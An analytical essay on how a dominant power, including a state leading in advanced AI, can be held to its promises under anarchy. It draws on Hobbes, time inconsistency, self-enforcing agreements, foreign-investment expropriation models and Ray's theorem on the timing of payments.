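# How a dominant power can be held to its promises when no authority stands above it

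## The problem of promises without an enforcer

A hegemon, or dominant power, is a state (or another actor) so much stronger than the rest that none of them can compel it alone. Like other states, hegemons promise to keep their markets open, defend weaker friends, leave some weapon unused, or share the gains of their position. Inside a country, a court backed by the police can order whoever breaks a contract to pay. Nobody enforces promises this way between states, and a state wronged by a hegemon can hardly do so alone. Political philosophers have long asked when such a promise deserves belief, and Thomas Hobbes put the question starkly in 1651. Scholars of international relations and economists who study contracts that no court enforces have also worked on it. The question has lately returned to public debate because some people who build artificial intelligence expect it to give one country,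 or a small group of countries, a larger lead than any earlier hegemon had.

### A promise to lead first and share afterwards

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what very capable AI could do for the world. It proposes that a coalition of democracies take a clear lead in powerful AI by securing the supply chain, scaling up quickly, and keeping advanced chips and the machines that make them away from authoritarian rivals. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025), a sympathetic commentary, quotes the central terms. The coalition would build "robust military superiority (the stick)" while offering the benefits of AI, "the carrot", to a growing number of countries that support its strategy for promoting democracy. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the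 1950s that gave other countries access to civilian nuclear technology. The remaining adversaries would grow more isolated until they were better off accepting the same bargain as everyone else, which was to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits".

The offer would open early, while the coalition was still building its lead, but the two sides' obligations fall due at different times. A state that stops competing does most of its part at the start, since dispersed engineers and lost years of research are slow to replace. The coalition has to provide medicines, growth and protection year after year, when it already has the lead it wanted. A government weighing the offer has to ask what would keep the deliveries coming in the tenth year. Corr expects the democracies to turn their superiority in AI into a permanent advantage and counts this in the plan's favour,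 but that permanence is a reason for a government receiving the benefits to worry.

Amodei revised the idea in June 2026. *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes a coalition whose members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. Trade and regulatory policy would spread AI's economic benefits among the members, and coordinated deployment could extend them to developing countries. Each nation would keep "full authority over its own affairs". The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit other countries as they met its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. The 2024 version instead required countries to stop competing in order to join. Amodei names no body that could judge whether the strongest member had kept its own promises.

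Other recent statements move away from the promise. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities on the condition, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, that China not overtake the United States and its allies. Zuckerberg, in *The Future is for Everyone*, a statement for Meta, holds that everyone can share in the coming abundance, but he rejects pursuing it through dominance, arguing that hoping for an absolute power to provide benevolently has not turned out well in the past. OpenAI, in *People must remain in control of the future*, likewise prefers a field in which many firms succeed to a race with one winner. Both companies would avoid having to trust a dominant party by not having one. The recent policy proposal closest to the 2024 plan is *Sharing the AI Windfall*,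 under which the United States government would share money or monitored access to its best models, partly to draw states into a coalition on safe development and partly to secure the American lead.

Washington's public position is more about leading than sharing. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump has opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which his administration calls "SI", for superintelligence. It also covers his November 2026 meeting with Xi Jinping in China, after which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a television interviewer that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision made with AI. No written statement from the talks contains the agreement.

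Those who would have to trust an American-led coalition have been slow to do so. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the September essay an attempt to uphold "Washington's monopolistic hegemony". The coalition strategy has Western critics too. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark reports that some people who discuss it call it "hegemony" in private, and he argues that it runs against American security interests. Neither reaction proves that the United States would break its word, but a promise of this kind works only if suspicious people believe it.

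### Anarchy and the timing of promises

Scholars of international relations use the word *anarchy* for the absence of any government above states. Order is still possible under anarchy, and states trade, sign treaties and mostly keep them, but when one refuses to comply, no higher authority can force it to. In June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States had already walked out of the proceedings. That October Nicaragua's supporters brought a resolution to the United Nations Security Council calling for full compliance with the judgment, and the United States vetoed it. Nicaragua had won its case, but no one was able to enforce the judgment against the United States.

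Under anarchy, the value of a commitment therefore depends on whether it is *credible*, meaning that others have reason to expect its maker to keep it. Game theorists apply a strict test, under which a promise is credible only if keeping it will be the rational choice when the time comes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals about AI, traces this test to Reinhard Selten and adds that, in practice, a rival may believe a promise that fails it. The strict test is still the better starting point for a cautious government, because it doesn't depend on the promiser's character.

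A promise made sincerely may still be broken, because the best plan to announce may no longer be the best one to carry out. Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*, and Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's 1977 paper *Rules Rather than Discretion* showed how it arises in economic policy. One of their examples is a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build houses there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams. But once the houses stand, protecting them is the better policy, even for a government that wants only the public good. People foresee this and build, and the government ends up paying for the dams.

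Their general argument has two periods. Let x₁ be what people do in the first period and π₂ the government's policy in the second. People choose x₁ partly by what they expect π₂ to be. A government planning in advance therefore counts both the effect of π₂ on the second period and the effect that expecting π₂ has on x₁. By the second period, x₁ has already happened, so a government choosing afresh ignores the second effect. The plan and the later choice agree only if that effect did not matter, either because expectations did not change x₁ or because the government did not care about the change.

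For a state on its way to dominance, x₁ is whatever the others do now (race, obstruct, attack or stand aside) and π₂ is the share that the state hands over later. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lead is worth 100 to the state, that determined resistance by the others would reduce this to 70, and that a believed promise to hand over 20 would persuade them not to resist. Before it has the lead, the state does better by making the promise and keeping it, which leaves it with 80 instead of 70. Once it has the lead and the others have not resisted, keeping the promise leaves it with 80 and breaking it leaves it with 100, so it breaks the promise if nothing else depends on the decision. The others can work this out in advance, so they resist, and the state ends up with 70, which is 10 less than it would have had if it could bind itself.

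This is why a dominant power may want to be bound. Patell and Guest worry that rivals who expect the worst of a future American lead might take extreme steps to prevent it, even at the risk of nuclear war. They therefore see restraint as a benefit to the United States rather than a favour to its adversaries.

Machiavelli advised princes that a prudent ruler need not keep his word when "the reasons which made him bind himself no longer exist". Telser (1987) quotes this passage at the start of *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, his account of agreements that last only while each party thinks itself better off continuing than stopping.

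### Hobbes on covenants and the sovereign

In *Leviathan*, written during the English civil wars and their aftermath, Hobbes claims that "covenants, without the sword, are but words" (chapter 17). By a covenant he means a contract in which at least one side performs later and the other has to trust it. He argues that where no common power stands over both sides, whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, because words alone are too weak to restrain ambition, greed and anger. His remedy is for everyone to agree with everyone else to hand their power to a sovereign, who then enforces all their other covenants. He saw that rulers themselves had not taken this step, and wrote that kings face one another like gladiators, with weapons pointed and eyes fixed.

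The other claim, in the eighteenth chapter, is that the sovereign cannot break the covenant because he is not a party to it. The subjects agree with one another to give him power, and he promises nothing in return. Hobbes considers the objection that a ruler might have made promises before taking power. He answers that the ruler could not have made them to the people as a body, since without a sovereign they are a crowd and not a single party to a contract. Any covenants he made with each person separately are void once he rules, because his subjects have authorised his acts as their own. Hobbes then adds an argument that holds even if one rejects the others. If a subject alleges a breach and the sovereign denies it, no judge can decide between them, and "it returns therefore to the sword again", which the sovereign holds. The sovereign cannot solve this by making laws for himself, since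 whoever can bind can also release, and so "he that is bound to himself only is not bound".

Two roughly equal states face only the difficulty that no higher authority can enforce their promises, and each can still retaliate if the other breaks its word. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972, either could have answered a violation by building defences itself, and both knew it. Hobbes thought that individuals, too, are equal enough for this sort of check, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. He used a related point against the "Foole", his name for someone who thinks it reasonable to break covenants whenever doing so is to his advantage. Hobbes replied that in a state of war nobody can hope to survive without confederates, and that others would accept a known covenant-breaker as a confederate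 only by mistake.

The reply assumes that the covenant-breaker needs help. The more a state can do alone, the less the reply applies to it. At the limit, the state is in the position of the Hobbesian sovereign, and those with claims against it have no judge to appeal to and no effective force of their own. A hegemon is therefore harder to bind than either of two equals. As with two equals, no enforcer stands above a hegemon and the weak who deal with it, but the wider the gap in power, the less the weak can enforce its promises themselves.

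A hegemon is only partly like Hobbes's sovereign, because other states have not authorised it to act for them. They keep their own governments and usually their own armies, and the hegemon signs treaties with them, so it can legally be in breach of them. Hobbes also thought subjects had some protection from their ruler. He argued that a monarch's riches, power and honour come only from the riches, strength and reputation of his subjects, so ruining them would ruin him. That protection is only as strong as the ruler's need for his subjects.

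### Three ways to bind a dominant power

When a promiser will do better by breaking its word, a remedy has to change the consequences of breaking it, what the promiser wants, or what the promiser can do. Patell and Guest make similar distinctions. A state can persuade its rivals that it would not want to exploit its advantage, or it can reshape its own future choices so that it has no incentive, or perhaps no ability, to do so.

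Most of the mechanisms that scholars have proposed make a dominant state worse off if it breaks its promise. When states deal with each other repeatedly, the weaker parties can stop cooperating after a breach. If the breach also damages the dominant state's reputation, states outside the original bargain may stop cooperating too. The political scientist David Lake's account of authority belongs mainly in this group, since a dominant state that abuses the authority others grant it stands to lose it. So does most of the political scientist John Ikenberry's account of how a leading state uses institutions to limit its own power, because a state that leaves or defies a joint body is worse off for doing so. The promiser can also provide hostages or place something valuable in escrow in advance, and forfeit them if it breaks the promise. All of these mechanisms require somebody able to impose the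 loss, and a loss large enough to outweigh the gain from the breach.

A promise is also safe if breaking it is *unwanted*. A state may keep its word because its voters, officials and leaders think they should, or because they regard the arrangement as their own. This is the only safeguard that does not obviously weaken as the promiser grows stronger, because no outsider has to punish anybody. But outsiders cannot see a government's motives, and motives change. Elections bring in new people, and Patell and Guest point out that rivals may expect even the current officeholders to turn aggressive as domination comes within reach.

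The remaining route is for the dominant power to give up in advance the means of breaking its promise, making a breach impossible or nearly so. Patell and Guest call such steps foreclosure guarantees. Their examples include AI systems that lack the capabilities needed to overwhelm another country, or that would refuse to help do so even when their operators ordered it. Such a guarantee would reassure rivals completely if they could be sure of it, but that would be difficult because they would have to verify the systems they knew about and also rule out hidden ones.

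Domestic constraints work in different ways. Voters who punish broken promises give leaders a reason to keep them. Officials who share a promise's aims do not want to break it. A court can block an order that would break the promise, but this removes the option only while the executive obeys.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The extreme case for all these mechanisms is a *decisive strategic advantage*. Patell and Guest, borrowing the definition from a forthcoming work by Coates, use the term for a lead that lets a state get the results it wants "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely. Ordinary hegemony meets neither condition. After 1945 the United States had the world's largest economy and, for four years, its only nuclear weapons, but it could not dictate events in Eastern Europe, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

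In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei points out that AI might produce such an advantage because each generation can help design the next, so the leader's margin may grow until nobody can close it. A country without comparable systems would then be outmatched in every contest, and he likens its position to that of mice at war with humans. He also doubts, though he isn't certain, that nuclear weapons would still deter a country with that lead.

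Patell and Guest are more sceptical. A state with a decisive advantage would have to push the expected harm from a retaliatory strike below a disastrous level, which requires meeting several demanding technical conditions at once. Coates thinks sole possession of powerful AI is unlikely to be enough. Governments may still act on the fear of a decisive advantage, but the uncertainty can also help a leading state that wants to reassure them. Rivals may need only a modest increase in confidence to hold back from war if they doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, or whether Washington would want to use it against them. Rivals that expect the advantage to be temporary need the promise to last only until the balance shifts again.

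## The condition under which a promise enforces itself

A hegemon that looks only to its own advantage will keep a promise as long as it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. The economist Lester Telser formalized this condition in a 1980 article on self-enforcing agreements, in which a party's only remedy for a violation is to end the relationship. A party stops cooperating if and only if its immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of continuing, which is what all its later gains are worth to it today. Telser used the rule to find which sequences of prices would keep a buyer and a seller trading, and when a group of sellers would find competition more profitable than collusion. Applied to a hegemon, the rule means that a promise is credible only if the immediate gain from breaking it never exceeds the expected present value of continued cooperation.

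### The largest share a hegemon will honour

Each year the weaker states cooperate willingly, perhaps by trading freely, hosting bases or leaving some technology to the hegemon. The hegemon gets v from this and at the end of the year owes them a promised share of it, c. If it reneges, it keeps all of v that year, but the others then stop cooperating. From the next year on it gets w a year, its *breakdown payoff*, which is what it can still secure after the others have withdrawn their help and retaliated as far as they can.

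The *discount factor*, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the hegemon values a gain next year relative to the same gain this year. With d = 0.9, a gain of 100 next year is worth 90 now, and a gain of 100 the year after is worth 81. A gain of x every year, starting this year, is worth x/(1 − d) now, or 10x when d = 0.9.

Keeping the promise for ever is therefore worth (v − c)/(1 − d). Breaking it brings v this year and w in every later year, which is worth v + dw/(1 − d). The hegemon does at least as well by keeping its word if

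(v − c)/(1 − d) ≥ v + dw/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives v − c ≥ (1 − d)v + dw, and rearranging leaves

c ≤ d(v − w).

The difference v − w is the *cooperation surplus*, the extra amount the hegemon gets each year when the others cooperate. The largest share it will honour is this surplus multiplied by the discount factor. The others end cooperation after any shortfall, so a hegemon that cheats does best to pay nothing, and smaller breaches need no separate analysis. Because conditions are the same every year, a promise worth keeping in one year is worth keeping in the next.

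The table gives some invented cases, all with d = 0.9.

| Situation | v | w | v − w | Largest share honoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hegemon needs the others for much of what it gets | 100 | 40 | 60 | 54 |
| It can get nearly everything without them | 100 | 95 | 5 | 4.5 |
| As above, but they can do it 20 a year of harm | 100 | 75 | 25 | 22.5 |
| It needs nothing from them and they cannot harm it | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
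| It is vastly richer and barely needs them | 10,000 | 9,990 | 10 | 9 |

In the first case, paying 54 leaves the hegemon with 46 a year, worth 460 now. Reneging brings 100 at once and then 40 a year, worth 360 now, for the same total of 460. At a share of 55, the hegemon would renege.

Patience helps only if there is a future surplus to lose. The first hegemon would honour a promise of up to 30 with a discount factor of d = 0.5, and up to 59.4 with d = 0.99. The second could never honour more than 5, whatever its discount factor. The fourth could honour nothing, because it has no future loss to weigh against the gain from breaking its promise today.

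Contrary to a common intuition, the last hegemon's wealth does not make it generous. Its income is a hundred times the first hegemon's, and 9 is only 0.09% of that income. It could easily afford more, but it would refuse to pay even 10, or 0.1%, because the others' cooperation is not worth that much to it. If such a hegemon paid more, its reason would have to lie outside the condition, for instance in what its leaders or voters want.

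### How leverage enters

Weaker states can hold the hegemon to its promise only by lowering w relative to v. They can withhold something, which the hegemon must then do without or use resources to replace, or they can inflict harm, which reduces w directly. Each unit of yearly loss they can threaten raises the share the hegemon will honour by d units, so the ability to inflict a loss of 20 a year raises the share in the table by 18, from 4.5 to 22.5.

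Their claim is no stronger if they need the share badly, or if they gave up a great deal for the promise and cannot take it back. Suppose a rival state closes its weapons programme in return for a share, and the closure is worth 10 a year to the hegemon. If the rival could reopen the programme as soon as the payments stopped, the 10 would be part of the surplus. If it cannot, the hegemon gets the 10 whether it pays or not, so v and w both rise by 10 and the difference between them stays the same. Governments weighing the 2024 offer to share the benefits of AI with states that stop competing would have to ask how much of what they gave up they could recover.

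A threat also has to be credible. If retaliation hurts the others more than it hurts the hegemon and wins them nothing, the hegemon may expect them not to retaliate, and w does not change. The hegemon may also expect them to relent. In the first case of the table, the others stop cooperating for good. If they instead resumed on the old terms after five years, the largest share would drop from 54 to about 47, or to about 28 if they resumed after one year.

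Delay in noticing a breach has a similar effect. If the hegemon can withhold the share for n years before anyone reacts, the discount factor in the condition becomes dⁿ. A hegemon that could secretly hold back for three years would honour about 44 in the first case, and one that could do so for ten years would honour about 21. Money payments are easy to count, but a breach of a promise to refrain from something, such as using a surveillance advantage, may go unnoticed for much longer.

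The condition sets only a ceiling on the share. The floor is what cooperating costs the weaker states, since they will refuse a share that does not cover it. Between the two, the outcome depends on bargaining and on what each side expects of the other. According to the *folk theorems* of game theory, summarised in Benoît and Krishna's *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (1996), when players care enough about the future, repeated play can support almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could force on it. These outcomes usually include never cooperating at all, because if each side expects the other to cheat, both are right to stay away. A surplus therefore makes a promise possible but does not guarantee that anyone will rely on it.

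### A known end date

The calculation so far assumes that the surplus lasts forever. Suppose instead that everyone knows it will last exactly ten years, after which the hegemon will do as well alone as with the others' help. If the others cooperate in year 10, the hegemon will keep their share, because losing their cooperation in year 11 would not hurt it. The others foresee this and refuse to cooperate in year 10. The hegemon then has no year-10 cooperation to lose by cheating in year 9, so it would keep that year's share too, and the others refuse in year 9. The same reasoning applies to year 8, and so on back to year 1. The agreement never starts, even though the hegemon would have needed the others' help for ten years.

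Rasmusen (2006) gives the textbook form of this argument for the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither did. If both players follow this argument, they betray each other in every round even when the game is repeated a fixed number of times. Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, apply the point to companies that build factories abroad. If the relationship had a final period, the host government would seize the factory then, and a company that knew this would not invest.

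The argument assumes that players look far ahead. People who play a known number of rounds often do cooperate for much of the game, and Benoît and Krishna think that models in which players are unsure of each other's motives fit this behaviour better. They also show that a fixed end does no harm if the last stage still contains a strong enough threat. That stage must have more than one stable outcome, and each player must prefer some of these outcomes to others. For instance, once the main bargain has ended, a hegemon and its former partners might settle into either friendly or frosty trade, and in both cases neither side could do better by changing course alone. If a record of broken promises leads to frosty trade and the hegemon minds this enough, it will keep its promises to the end. In terms of the condition, some surplus remains, because the others can still do something that matters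 to the hegemon.

Cooperation can also fail in a game that has no last round. In another of their examples, two players get 2 each per round if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. A player who cheats a cooperator gets x, and the victim loses 3. The chance of a further round falls over time towards one half without ever reaching it. If x is 4, players can cooperate throughout as long as the chances of continuing start high enough, but if x is 5, they cannot cooperate even in the first round. Late in the game, the future rounds are worth about 2 to a player who cooperates, while cheating gains x − 2, which is 2 when x is 4 and 3 when x is 5. When x is 5, both players know that cooperation must eventually fail, so the agreement unravels back to the first round, as it would if the game had a known last round.

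A hegemon's promise can unravel in the same way, even if the others do not expect the surplus to vanish completely. They only have to foresee a time after which the largest share the hegemon will honour is permanently less than the smallest share they will accept.

A promise can still hold if nobody knows when the hegemon's need for the others will end. If there is a chance h each year that the need ends before the next year begins, d(1 − h) replaces d in the condition, because a future year of cooperation may never come. With d = 0.9 and h = 0.1, the first hegemon in the table would honour a share of 0.81 × 60, or 48.6. The surplus lasts ten years on average, as long as in the example with a known date, where no share was safe. The backward argument fails here because no year is known in advance to be the last. The share shrinks as the end becomes more likely, to 27 when the chance that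 the surplus ends within the year is one in two, and to 5.4 when it is nine in ten.

The promise can hold even if the hegemon knows the date, as long as the others don't. Each year before the last, the hegemon compares the share it could keep now with the cooperation it would lose next year, so the condition is the same as before. It pays up to 54 until the final year and then stops, so the others lose one year's share. If they learn the date too, they have no reason to begin cooperating. A dominant power that announces when it will be self-sufficient in a critical technology may therefore undermine its own promises.

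### Klein's self-enforcing range

The condition also shows how much circumstances can worsen before a promise fails. Klein (1996), in *Why Hold-Ups Occur*, studies this in contracts between companies. A *hold-up* occurs when one party uses the other's dependence to force better terms after the deal is made. Klein argues that companies rely on courts to enforce some written terms and, for the rest, on what he calls private enforcement capital, roughly what each party stands to lose if the other ends the relationship. Together these define a *self-enforcing range*, the set of conditions under which both sides prefer to keep their promises. Hold-ups occur when market changes push the relationship outside this range.

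Under a 1967 contract, the aluminium producer Alcoa smelted metal for Essex, a wire maker, at a price tied partly to a general index of industrial prices. In the 1970s electricity prices rose much faster than the index, and Alcoa faced losses of tens of millions of dollars. Essex could resell the cheap metal at the market price, so it had a strong incentive to enforce the contract's exact terms. Alcoa went to court, which rewrote the price formula in 1980. No one had to plan the hold-up, because the contract had suited both companies until the price of electricity changed.

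A hegemon's enforcement capital is the value of the future cooperation it would forfeit by breaking its promise, minus the shares it would have paid. With d = 0.9, this is nine times v − c − w. For the first hegemon, with v = 100 and w = 40, a promise of 20 a year gives enforcement capital of 9 × 40, or 360, while a promise of 50 gives 9 × 10, or 90. If an epidemic makes the medicines it has promised abroad worth 100 at home for one year, the hegemon that promised 20 still delivers them, because keeping them would save 100 but forfeit 360. The hegemon that promised 50 keeps them, because it would forfeit only 90.

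A lasting change in conditions can also break a promise. The promise of 20 holds until w reaches about 78, but the promise of 54 fails as soon as w rises above 40. A dominant power that wants to be believed in bad years as well as good ones should therefore promise well below its ceiling. Weaker states likewise have reason to prefer a modest promise that holds over a wide range of conditions to a generous one that holds over a very narrow one.

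Klein describes two ways contract terms can make limited enforcement capital more effective. They can control behaviour directly, which leaves less to trust, or they can shift enforcement capital from one party to the other to match the conditions the parties expect. Direct control needs a court, and states dealing with a hegemon seldom have one that it must obey. They can still shift enforcement capital, since that needs only an agreement about timing. It makes sense to give the hegemon the most to lose in the years when it will be most tempted to break its promises.

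### Governments that can seize foreign factories

Economists who study foreign investment have described in detail how to arrange this timing. When a company builds a factory abroad, the host government has the legal right to expropriate it. The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes issues binding judgments, but Thomas and Worrall point out that it cannot extract more compensation than the host is willing to pay. The company's only protection is that the host wants more investment later.

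In their model, the company chooses how much to invest each year, and the two agree on how much of the output goes to the host. After production the host can confiscate all the output, and the company can respond by never investing again. The simplest contract keeps investment the same every year and gives the host a constant share of the profit. If the host doesn't value the future enough, it would confiscate the output from the efficient amount of investment, so the company would have to invest less.

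Thomas and Worrall then improve on this contract by delaying the payments to the host. A host that does not mind risk cares only about the total present value of what it receives, so the delay leaves it no worse off. As the delayed payments approach, the host has more to lose by confiscating, so the company can safely invest more in those later years, which makes the arrangement more profitable. Investment therefore starts below the efficient amount and rises until it reaches that amount or the host is taking all the expected profit. The result still holds if the host dislikes risk, but not too much.

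Thomas and Worrall (1990, 1994) report that the company's expected future returns decline as the relationship goes on. They connect this with what the economist Raymond Vernon called the *obsolescing bargain* in 1971, in which a host improves its own terms once the company has sunk its money in the ground. Rich countries do this too. Britain changed its basic tax rate on North Sea oil several times, from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982. Vernon's hosts exploit assets that the company cannot remove, but in Thomas and Worrall's model the decline is part of the best contract the two sides could have signed at the start, so worsening terms do not by themselves show that the host has cheated.

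The historical record fits the theory only loosely. According to figures cited by Thomas and Worrall, governments in 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 foreign firms to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976, but these firms made up only 4.4% of the book value of foreign-owned firms in those countries. Another estimate, for 1956 to 1972, is that governments expropriated nearly a fifth of all assets without compensation, mostly in Cuba. Most investments survived without an enforcer, as one would expect if host governments wanted more investment. But the largest seizures followed revolutions or independence, and a new government with different aims may not make the same calculation as its predecessor.

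Companies also found ways to preserve the surplus. Some put different parts of a process in different countries, or used technology that the host could not run without them. Others invested in stages to have, in the words of one study of chemical firms, "something new to offer when host authorities pressed in". Imperial Oil cancelled its Cold Lake tar sands project in Canada in 1981, and when it later resumed the project, it divided the work into six stages.

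A punishment that comes too early loses its power to deter, as happened in Sri Lanka. In 1962 the government nationalised some of the petrol distribution facilities of three American oil companies. In 1963 the United States cut off its aid, as an American law, the Hickenlooper Amendment, required. Sri Lanka responded by nationalising almost all the remaining petrol marketing facilities. With the aid gone, it was already getting its breakdown payoff. The United States had no further aid to withhold, and Sri Lanka no longer had a promise to keep.

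The host in these cases was usually much weaker than the company's home country. It controlled the factory and could break the agreement, but it was restrained by its need for capital and technology that it could not supply itself. A hegemon can also break its agreements, but it may not depend on its partners in this way. The company can also safely keep its money at home, while weaker states have to live with the hegemon whatever they decide. And the staging that protected Imperial Oil works only for cooperation that can be divided into steps. A state can open its markets one sector at a time, but it will find it much harder to give up a race for a decisive weapon in small, reversible steps.

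### Ray's theorem

Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, showed that the pattern in foreign investment is very general. He considers a *principal* and an *agent*, such as an employer and a worker or a lender and a borrower, who make a new agreement every period, indefinitely. Each can see everything the other has done, and they discount the future at the same rate. Every agreement includes a transfer, such as money. The principal can refuse to deal at the start of a period, but once it has entered that period's agreement it must carry it out. The agent can renege on the current agreement, and it then gets the immediate gain plus the value of whatever follows.

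Ray also needs three technical conditions. Raising the transfer must not benefit an agent who defaults more than one who complies. The agent's temptation to default must prevent the parties from doing as well as they would with an enforcer, which usually means that the discount factor is not too close to 1. The lower limit on what the agent can receive in any one period must not bind in every period, a condition that holds whenever some worthwhile agreement is possible.

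A self-enforcing sequence of agreements is *efficient* if no other self-enforcing sequence gives one party more without giving the other less. Ray's main theorem is that every efficient sequence reaches, after a finite number of dates, the terms that are best for the agent among all self-enforcing sequences. The initial balance of bargaining power affects only how long this takes. A strong principal collects most of the gains during a long early phase, while a weak one has a short early phase or none. After that phase, the principal gets just enough to keep it in the relationship.

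The proof uses the same idea as delaying the host's payments. If the principal could always expect to come out ahead, it could take a little from the agent today and repay it later with interest. The agent would be no worse off overall, but from tomorrow it would have more to lose by reneging, so the two could safely do more together and both could gain. An efficient sequence leaves no such improvement unused, so the principal must eventually reach a point at which it has nothing more to offer. In Ray's example of a job, the worker at first works harder each year for no net benefit, and later receives a much higher wage that leaves the employer with no further profit.

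In a bargain with a hegemon, the weaker states are the principal, because they can decline to start a new round of cooperation but can hardly default halfway through one, while the hegemon can withhold their share at any time. If Ray's assumptions hold, an efficient bargain gives the weaker states their gains early, then shifts towards the terms that suit the hegemon best, until the weaker states receive only enough to keep them cooperating. The 2024 offer on AI has the opposite order, with the other states performing first.

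The first hegemon in the table shows why the order of payments matters. If cooperating costs the others 10 a year, they will continue only for a share of at least 10. A flat share of 54 a year for ever is worth 540 now. The hegemon could instead hand over its whole 100 for six years, about 44 in the seventh, and 10 a year from then on. This schedule is also worth 540, and in every year the hegemon does at least as well by keeping to it as by reneging, but the promise is more robust. Under the flat schedule the hegemon is always only just willing to pay, so any rise in w ends the payments. From the eighth year of the second schedule, w could rise to almost 89 before the hegemon stopped paying, and by then the others would already have received most of what it owed them.

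In this example v is fixed, so the early payments only make the promise safer. Ray's result is stronger because he lets the scale of cooperation vary. The more the others entrust to the party that can renege, the more it has to gain by reneging, and rewarding it later allows them to entrust it with more. But early payment protects the others only if the hegemon cannot take it back. The hegemon could seize a stockpile of medicines or freeze a bank account, which would add to its gain from breaking the agreement, but it could not take back foreign scientists' knowledge of how to produce a vaccine.

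Ray describes several cases in which the drift weakens or disappears. If the parties are patient enough to achieve everything they could with an enforcer, the terms need not move towards the agent. If the principal can replace the agent without loss, it will drop each agent as soon as the terms begin to worsen, and only unchanging agreements survive. An employer with many applicants is in this position. To some extent, so were the smaller states that could turn from one superpower to the other during the Cold War, but states that face a single hegemon have nobody else to turn to. The drift also disappears if the parties bargain again every period with the same relative strength as at the start, which helps the weaker side only if it keeps that strength.

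Thomas and Worrall (2010) note in *Dynamic Relational Contracts with Credit Constraints* that the case for postponing rewards weakens if the party that might renege cares less about the future than the other does. A leader who faces an election in two years may put little value on a reward that arrives in ten, and would ask for the gains at once. Ray did not work out whether the effect of this impatience outweighs the benefit of postponing rewards.

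The 2010 paper mainly examines agreements that both parties can break. Rewards can then be postponed for at most one of them, and which one depends on how they split the gains at the start. The agreement still settles after a finite time, but on the terms that maximise the parties' joint gains. If those gains are smaller than an enforcer could achieve, both parties end up indifferent between keeping the agreement and breaking it. This gives weaker states a reason to keep some ability to break the bargain themselves. A state that could quietly resume the programme it gave up would still have to receive enough in the tenth year to make resuming it unattractive.

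## What a widening gap in power does to an agreement

The gap in power between a hegemon and its partners differs from case to case and can widen while an agreement is in force, though the hegemon's strength has been held constant in this report so far. Several models vary the size of the gap, and the oldest of them concern tariffs.

### When the larger country wins a tariff war

A country that buys much of the world's supply of a good can lower the price it pays foreign sellers by taxing imports. The tariff raises the good's price at home, so people buy less of it and foreign sellers have to accept a lower price. A small country buys too little to move the price, so its tariff only distorts what its own people buy and make. When two large countries tax each other's goods, both usually end up poorer than under free trade, so each has a reason to sign an agreement.

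Kennan and Riezman (1988), in *Do Big Countries Win Tariff Wars?*, modelled two countries that each start with a stock of two goods and trade them. They found that a substantially bigger country can expect to gain from a tariff war even after the other retaliates. Syropoulos (2002), in *Optimum Tariffs and Retaliation Revisited*, extended the result to economies that also produce goods. He proved that the larger country prefers a tariff war to free trade above some relative size, but his method does not show what that size is. Melatos, Raimondos and Gibson (2019), in *Who Wins a Trade War?*, used simulations that Hamilton and Whalley published in 1983 to calculate that the larger country wins once it is about 1.8 times the size of its partner. This threshold depends on assumptions about tastes and technology. In the 2019 paper's own simulations, a small country could beat a larger one if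 its consumers switched easily enough between goods.

Above the threshold, the smaller country's main threat stops working. The large country now gets more each year in a tariff war (w) than under free trade (v), so it would leave a free trade agreement even if it owed no share, and the small country has to compensate it for staying. McLaren (1994), in *Size, Sunk Costs, and Judge Bowker's Objection to Free Trade*, published as a journal article in 1997, points out that this compensation need not be money. Between Canada and the United States, he suggests, it could be a concession on acid rain, energy sales or support for an American embargo.

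Hidden payments of this kind might explain why so many unequal countries sign trade agreements. The number of regional agreements in force rose from 22 in 1990 to over 380 in 2024, according to *Exchanging tariffs with rules in trade agreements*, and many of them join countries of very different size. Kilolo (2018), in *Do big countries always win a tariff war?*, writes that large economies initiate most of the agreements notified to the World Trade Organization. He calls this a puzzle for Kennan and Riezman's prediction and explains it by arguing that the outcome of a tariff war also depends on how much of each good a country needs to consume.

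McLaren shows that as a small country shrinks relative to its large partner, the large country's benefit from imposing a tariff on it falls towards zero, but the tariff that maximises this benefit does not. The large country therefore still has a reason to impose a tariff, but a weak one that some modest outside consideration could outweigh. The world also has less to gain from an agreement between unequal countries. In a model by Felbermayr and his co-authors, the total loss from tariff wars grows as countries become more similar in size.

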